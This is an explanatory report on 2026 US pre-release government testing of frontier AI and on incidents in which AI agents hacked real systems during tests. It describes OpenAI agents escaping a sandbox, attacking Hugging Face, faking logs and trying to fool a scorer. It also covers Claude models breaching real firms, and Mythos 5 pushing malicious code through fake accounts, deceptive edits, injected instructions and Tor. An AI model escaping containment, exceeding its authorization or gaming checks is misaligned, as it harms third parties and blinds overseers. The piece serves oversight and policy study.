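# Secure government testing of frontier AI models in the United States: access before release, what agencies can see, and the bills of 2026

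## What pre-release testing is and which agencies do it

In secure government testing of frontier AI models, public agencies examine the most capable AI systems under controlled conditions, usually before developers release them. Developers in the United States take part voluntarily, but during 2026 several members of Congress proposed making participation a legal requirement. One of them, Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, before release. On July 21, 2026, after Warner had made his proposal, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *White House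 monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident*, Warner said the break-in was "precisely why" the country needed "secure testing with government agencies engaged and having visibility throughout the process".

That phrase leaves open what an agency would see, and when. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes his bill as setting up "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner compared the idea to safety standards for drugs and cars, which apply to products that are going to be sold. The timing matters because OpenAI (2026) called the most capable model in the Hugging Face break-in an "internal-only research prototype". An agency that tested models only when they were about to be released would never have seen it.

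### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law or bill sets a different threshold. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet, so an outside tester needs their cooperation. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body, housed within the standards agency NIST. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated an open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

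An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Pre-release testing is evaluation before the developer offers the model to customers or the public. OpenAI's agents were working on an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from outside systems. OpenAI's sandbox had one opening, a server through which the models could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out of the sandbox.

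Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Developers often switch them off for capability tests because a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI had reduced them for this test. The version being tested can therefore be more dangerous than the one customers later get.

Internal use is a developer's running of its own model, for any purpose, including research and tests, before releasing it or without planning to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that after the break-in, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked for more visibility into "how AI companies are using their own AI internally", not only into pre-release tests.

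### One model from training to release

When an American company trains a model on machines it controls, the federal government's role is mostly to give advice. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices recommend that a developer carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run and start the run only once its own leadership is satisfied with the result.

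Developers can start using a model internally well before any outsider knows it exists. An agency could get involved at this stage if the developer invited it, or if a law required developers to report models they use only internally.

Evaluations come next, or at the same time. The developer runs its own and may bring in outside testers. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) usually get involved at this stage. Some models are not released after being evaluated. In late September, OpenAI dropped the release of a model called Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). If a rule sets the deadline for government access by counting back from the release date, a company that cancels the release early enough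 may never have to provide that access.

Many developers then offer a model to selected customers before everyone else. A deadline tied only to the public launch would not prevent these customers from getting the model before the government does. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, asks developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 calendar days before a model enters interstate or foreign commerce. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the NSA could not delay the release or compel the developer to fix anything.

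Testing can continue after public release. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with three developers also cover this period, and UK AISI tests models both before and after launch. Nobody can recall published weights, but if a model runs on the company's own servers, even a late finding is useful because the company can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June.

### Four kinds of visibility

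Government testing usually means that agency staff give a model questions and tasks and measure what it does. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure the model's underlying ability. Testers learn how the model behaves in the agency's tests during the days or weeks they have it, but not what it did earlier inside the developer's network.

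To do that, an agency would have to read the developer's test records, meaning the logs of what each agent did, the scores, and the observers' notes. A company's published account is a poor substitute. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*. Two weeks later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More test records should exist from now on, because under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September, developers are to commission independent outside assessments. However, the audit reports, as Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*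 (2026) describes them, go to independent committees of the companies' boards rather than to an agency.

Incident reports reach the government after something has gone wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides of a May workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority and distinguishes it from information sharing, the ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. A report can contain only what somebody noticed. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI took responsibility, without yet knowing its source. The October practices also call for reports of near-misses, events that stopped short of an incident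 but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Often only the developer will know that one happened.

Staff on site could watch an evaluation while it ran, inspect the sandbox and question the engineers. The phrase "throughout the process" in Warner's bill fits this kind of visibility best, although the bill's central duty is to give access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has some of this visibility, and credits its close work with companies for "privileged access to their development approaches". CISA has experience examining an organization's defenses by invitation. Bennet (2026) reported in August, in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, that the agency's red team, staff who play the part of attackers, had tested two critical infrastructure organizations at their request. At one of them, the team broke into several workstations and moved on to other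 systems, and the security center never flagged it. Neither organization was an AI developer, but a sandbox escape is partly a failure of the network around the model, and an agency that only runs the model on its own machines would not find weaknesses in the developer's network.

### The agencies

The American AI centers changed their names in the autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Their duties are easier to follow under the older names.

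The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department and develops measurement methods, guidelines and voluntary standards. It is not a regulator, and companies follow its AI guidance by choice.

CAISI is part of NIST. It makes testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name. It cannot compel a company to do anything, and NIST says developers work with it "on a voluntary basis".

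The NSA's AI Security Center looks for vulnerabilities in AI and promotes its secure use in national security systems and among defense suppliers, as described in NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. It works through partnerships with industry and has no right to demand a model, which Warner's bill would change.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect critical infrastructure and shares responsibility with the NSA and the Treasury for developing the classified tests that the June order called for. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions that some organizations are legally required to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. That duty does not require anyone to hand over a model.

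UK AISI is a research body with more than 100 technical staff. The British government's page *AI Security Institute* now places it in the Cabinet Office. It tests models under voluntary agreements, but it is not a regulator and does not label systems safe or unsafe (techUK, 2024).

None of the five can order a developer to provide access to its models. Britain's position looked weak in September, when reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK testers until a US review was complete. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned against assuming that access to another country's technology would be permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Nuala Polo of the Ada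 Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected that the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The federal government did use compulsion in 2026, but through export controls rather than through its testers. In June the Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. It then removed both from public access worldwide because, according to Lau and colleagues, it had no way to block only foreign users. CAISI's director joined the talks on restoring access, but the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, held the legal power.

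### Events from April to December 2026

The June roundup by Lau and colleagues and the *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cover most of the summer's events.

- April: CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- May 5: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those of August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which MeriTalk says it has renegotiated.
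- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary pre-release review.
- Mid-June: Commerce imposes export controls on Anthropic's two models.
- June 26: Commerce lets roughly 100 vetted US companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again.
- Late June: OpenAI restricts its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted US organizations at the White House's request.
- June 30: Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic.
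- July 14: The White House announces Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion.
- July 21: OpenAI says its models were responsible; Warner introduces the Secure AI Development Act.
- July 23: Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, on shutting down models that escape control.
- Late July: Six House members propose audits by accredited private auditors, as told by Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*.
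- July 30: Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests.
- Early August: OpenAI discloses incidents in tests run by UK AISI and the firm Irregular, covered in Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı*.
- August 4: Warner and four other Senate Democrats question how the administration is applying its June order, in a letter announced in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).
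- August 26: OpenAI publishes its investigation report.
- September 10: Axios reports Hawley's inquiry.
- September 23: Australia's prime minister reveals a June breach of a government site, the subject of Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*.
- September 25: OpenAI says its models may have gone after government websites, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*.
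- September 29: AI companies and Trump sign the White House Accord.
- October 12: Narayan confirms that UK AISI is testing the latest models.
- October 16: NIST, the NSA and CISA publish their voluntary incident practices.
- Early December: NIST is taking comments, until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person.

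## The July 2026 break-ins during company tests

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through part of its live production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. The company had caught the activity with its own AI-assisted monitoring, but it did not know which model was behind it. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model without any. It did not raise the possibility that a leading developer was running a test.

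When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack records with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity around the package server in its test environment, but nobody at OpenAI connected this with Hugging Face until July 20, when staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

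In the July 21 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately reduced safeguards for the test, ExploitGym. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and described a second, even more capable model only as a "pre-release model". A week later it corrected that description, saying the second model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release.

Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline on July 27, according to the security company Elastic. The timeline is 23 pages long, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI contributed to it. It puts the number of hacking actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13 at more than 17,600, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

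### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 moved the start of the incident back to the spring. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and agents came to use the server as a message board, which OpenAI had never intended. By May 26 agents were also using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both uses in late May, but the leaders who later handled the July alerts did not know what the message board meant.

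On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to pass messages and access other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and on July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board.

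Between July 11 and July 13, the agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and they copied some private data and code. According to Hugging Face, the agents gained access to five customer datasets. Some agents then turned back to OpenAI's network. On July 19, agents running a different internal model picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind and gained full control of a research computing cluster. This model came from the same family as Astra, whose release OpenAI dropped in September.

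Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI had seen parts of its agents' behavior weeks earlier, but it linked that behavior to Hugging Face only a week after the attack ended.

It is much harder to say when a US agency found out. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had reported the incident to law enforcement, but did not name the agencies. On July 23, Reuters' Courtney Rozen reported, citing a White House official, that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed. Rozen did not report when he was briefed or by whom. The same day, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI had not replied. OpenAI's account of its initial response covers its dealings with Hugging Face, with the maker of the package server and with outside consultants, but mentions no government agency.

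Vetted customers had been using GPT-5.6 Sol since late June, but only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used the research prototype.

### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI did not pay them. They worked from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

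*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to impossible tasks. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified weakness does not work in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Stuck agents started looking for ways to cheat and came across traces of the others on the package server. One left a message on the evening of July 8, and within hours more than 50 agents had joined the board. By July 13 about 1,200 had used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

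OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the test's scorer seemed to matter more to the agents than stealing answers. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the flags without solving anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and come to believe that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how.

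The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The attack therefore could not have improved any agent's score, and nobody could have learned about the attack or the agents' mistake from the scores.

At least 20 percent of the agents also showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned in writing about deceiving the automated scorer, but never about deceiving people.

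OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed to seven questions. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, or its response. The company could redact anything that was not public, and it removed some detail about how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators could not run the prototype themselves. The three of them had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

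### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations.

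Claude's route to the internet was much simpler than the one at OpenAI, because Claude did not have to break out of anything. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also set no limit on where Claude could look.

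In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the company as real.

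Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its cybersecurity tests, scanning about 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as severe. It disclosed the fourth incident on September 9.

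Anthropic discovered all four cases itself, at least one of them months after it happened. The two victims it had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing, although PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package. According to its July 30 post, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organizations on July 27, and it also notified PyPI. The post does not mention a government agency. The company says all four incidents happened during the kind of tests it regularly runs before release. It sells Opus 4.7 and has released Mythos 5, but the research model was for internal use.

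In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' dispositions. On this account, Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, the company had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements about them.

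An experiment had helped to change the company's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI run after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. The research model, which had seemed a success in July because it stopped on its own, continued attacking in most of the reruns.

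Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. It also admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how much the improvement means.

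METR agreed to investigate all four incidents on terms more generous than OpenAI's. It gets an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats a UK government test of Mythos 5 as a separate matter because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

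Meta also disclosed a break-in at around the same time as Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies during tests, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

### Careless engineering or misaligned behavior

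People disagree about whether the incidents happened because developers ran dangerous tests carelessly or because the models did things they had reason to know were wrong. The answer affects whether a government tester should mainly examine a company's network and alarms or the model.

Most of the evidence of carelessness comes from OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the August report describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculated that the version of the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, stresses that employees made decisions at every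 step, including how quickly to restart testing after they found agents escaping. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

The bad sandbox explains how the agents got out, but it cannot alone explain why some of them attacked Hugging Face, since others with the same message board and the same way out refused to join and gave their reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they realized that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because it had no authorization to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took that as permission.

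OpenAI also found signs of the behavior in training. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The training process rewarded this, making such behavior more likely in future. During one training run that fed into the prototype, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

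Interpreting the incidents as misalignment also has limits. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observes that in both companies' incidents the models seemed intent on finishing their assigned tests, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task. The models' behavior also depended heavily on the set-up. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

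The published evidence supports both explanations for OpenAI, misalignment and bad engineering, and they are connected. The company had trained a model to be extremely persistent, sometimes rewarded it for breaking rules, gave it impossible tasks and ran it without the monitoring that would have caught it. Bad engineering contributed to the misaligned behavior and also failed to contain it. Anthropic reached a similar position by August 31, when it blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

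### What followed

OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights and stopped training it. It also paused a stage of training on the models it did plan to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in any test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and set conditions that partners must meet before running such models without safeguards.

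The government still relied mainly on what the companies chose to publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said at a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. Axios reported in September that Congress had not defined what counts as an incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, published by the policy institute IAPS, urged Congress to ask OpenAI whether it had internal rules on when to tell the government, and whether it had followed them.

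A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement refers to a model that OpenAI "released" in July, but the company described it as an internal prototype.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment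 to test models it knew to be dangerous.

Bonta is asking for court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

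OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and that the full scope of the problem is therefore still unknown.

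## The UK government test that attacked a real software project

In late July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing their own tests, a government test also went wrong. Between July 25 and July 28, AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was evaluating tried to deceive and hack real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything to do this.

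Like the tests in Anthropic's incidents, this was a capture-the-flag exercise. It took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble a real organization's systems. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. The institute also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. Both choices were common practice among evaluators. The institute did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

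AISI stresses that nobody can buy these models in the configurations it tested. This is only limited reassurance, because Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, so some customers had the model before this test took place. Anthropic does not sell it to the general public, but iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that invited organizations get it without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

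### What the agents did

In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the methods the exercise was designed for, and failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then found that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and mistook a stranger's project there for its target's. It proposed a change to the project's code that contained malicious instructions. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the intended target is expected to install.

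The project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, rejected the change. Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to vouch for the code. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people files and messages through a file-transfer service, and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and obey them. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out.

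One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. OpenAI's agents had built something similar on their package server, but these agents' messages were public.

The institute found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also admits that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The maintainer, who did not work for the institute, was careful, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment.

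The institute was not monitoring the evaluation itself, and it discovered the attack only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Mythos 5 was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. By then it was July 28, three days after the behavior began.

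In several runs, a mistake in the test instructions made matters worse by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the models. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation organization Apollo Research, called the institute's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and thought it was right to disclose the incident. The two views are compatible, because a test of what a model can do to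 real systems needs some realism, but the institute's test had that realism without the supervision to go with it. The institute said it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### The replays

In August, the institute could not say whether Mythos 5 had known that its targets were real. Researchers at the institute and at Anthropic each investigated, shared their findings with each other, and published separately on October 23.

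In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulator with no internet access, where another AI model made up the outside world's responses. When an agent has done more work than it can keep in view, it summarises the work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona", which the model had used for real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

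With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, from which it could have worked out that it should not attack, it continued the attack in every run, counting runs in which it only made preparations. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. The original test included no such order.

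Anthropic's own replays had a more encouraging result when the model was warned before the attack began. According to Infobae, a warning in its notes about harm to real people cut the share of runs in which it started an attack from 83 percent to 13 percent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum", in which the model's progress notes led it to believe that its plan had been approved. Timing probably explains most of the difference from the institute's result, since Mythos 5 had already taken some action against the maintainer in the institute's replays.

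Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Mythos 5 also argued that 2026 was in the future, so the world must be synthetic. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue its task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they knew too little about Anthropic's training to check. They saw full chains of thought and unredacted transcripts, which is more than most outside testers get, but still couldn't establish the cause.

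In the replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison, from more than one company, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their behavior was narrower when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The researchers also built 100 new simulated challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

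| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
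| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model stopped by practical obstacles may attack once they are gone. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs the model correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and the two organizations disagree about why. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) says the improvement could have come from better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models considered it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues would not credit the improvement to alignment. This is a problem for any agency that hopes to certify a model by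 testing it, because the model's good behavior may depend on recognizing the test.

Anthropic and the institute's researchers also disagree about monitoring. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers are more worried, citing Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

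### What the institute changed

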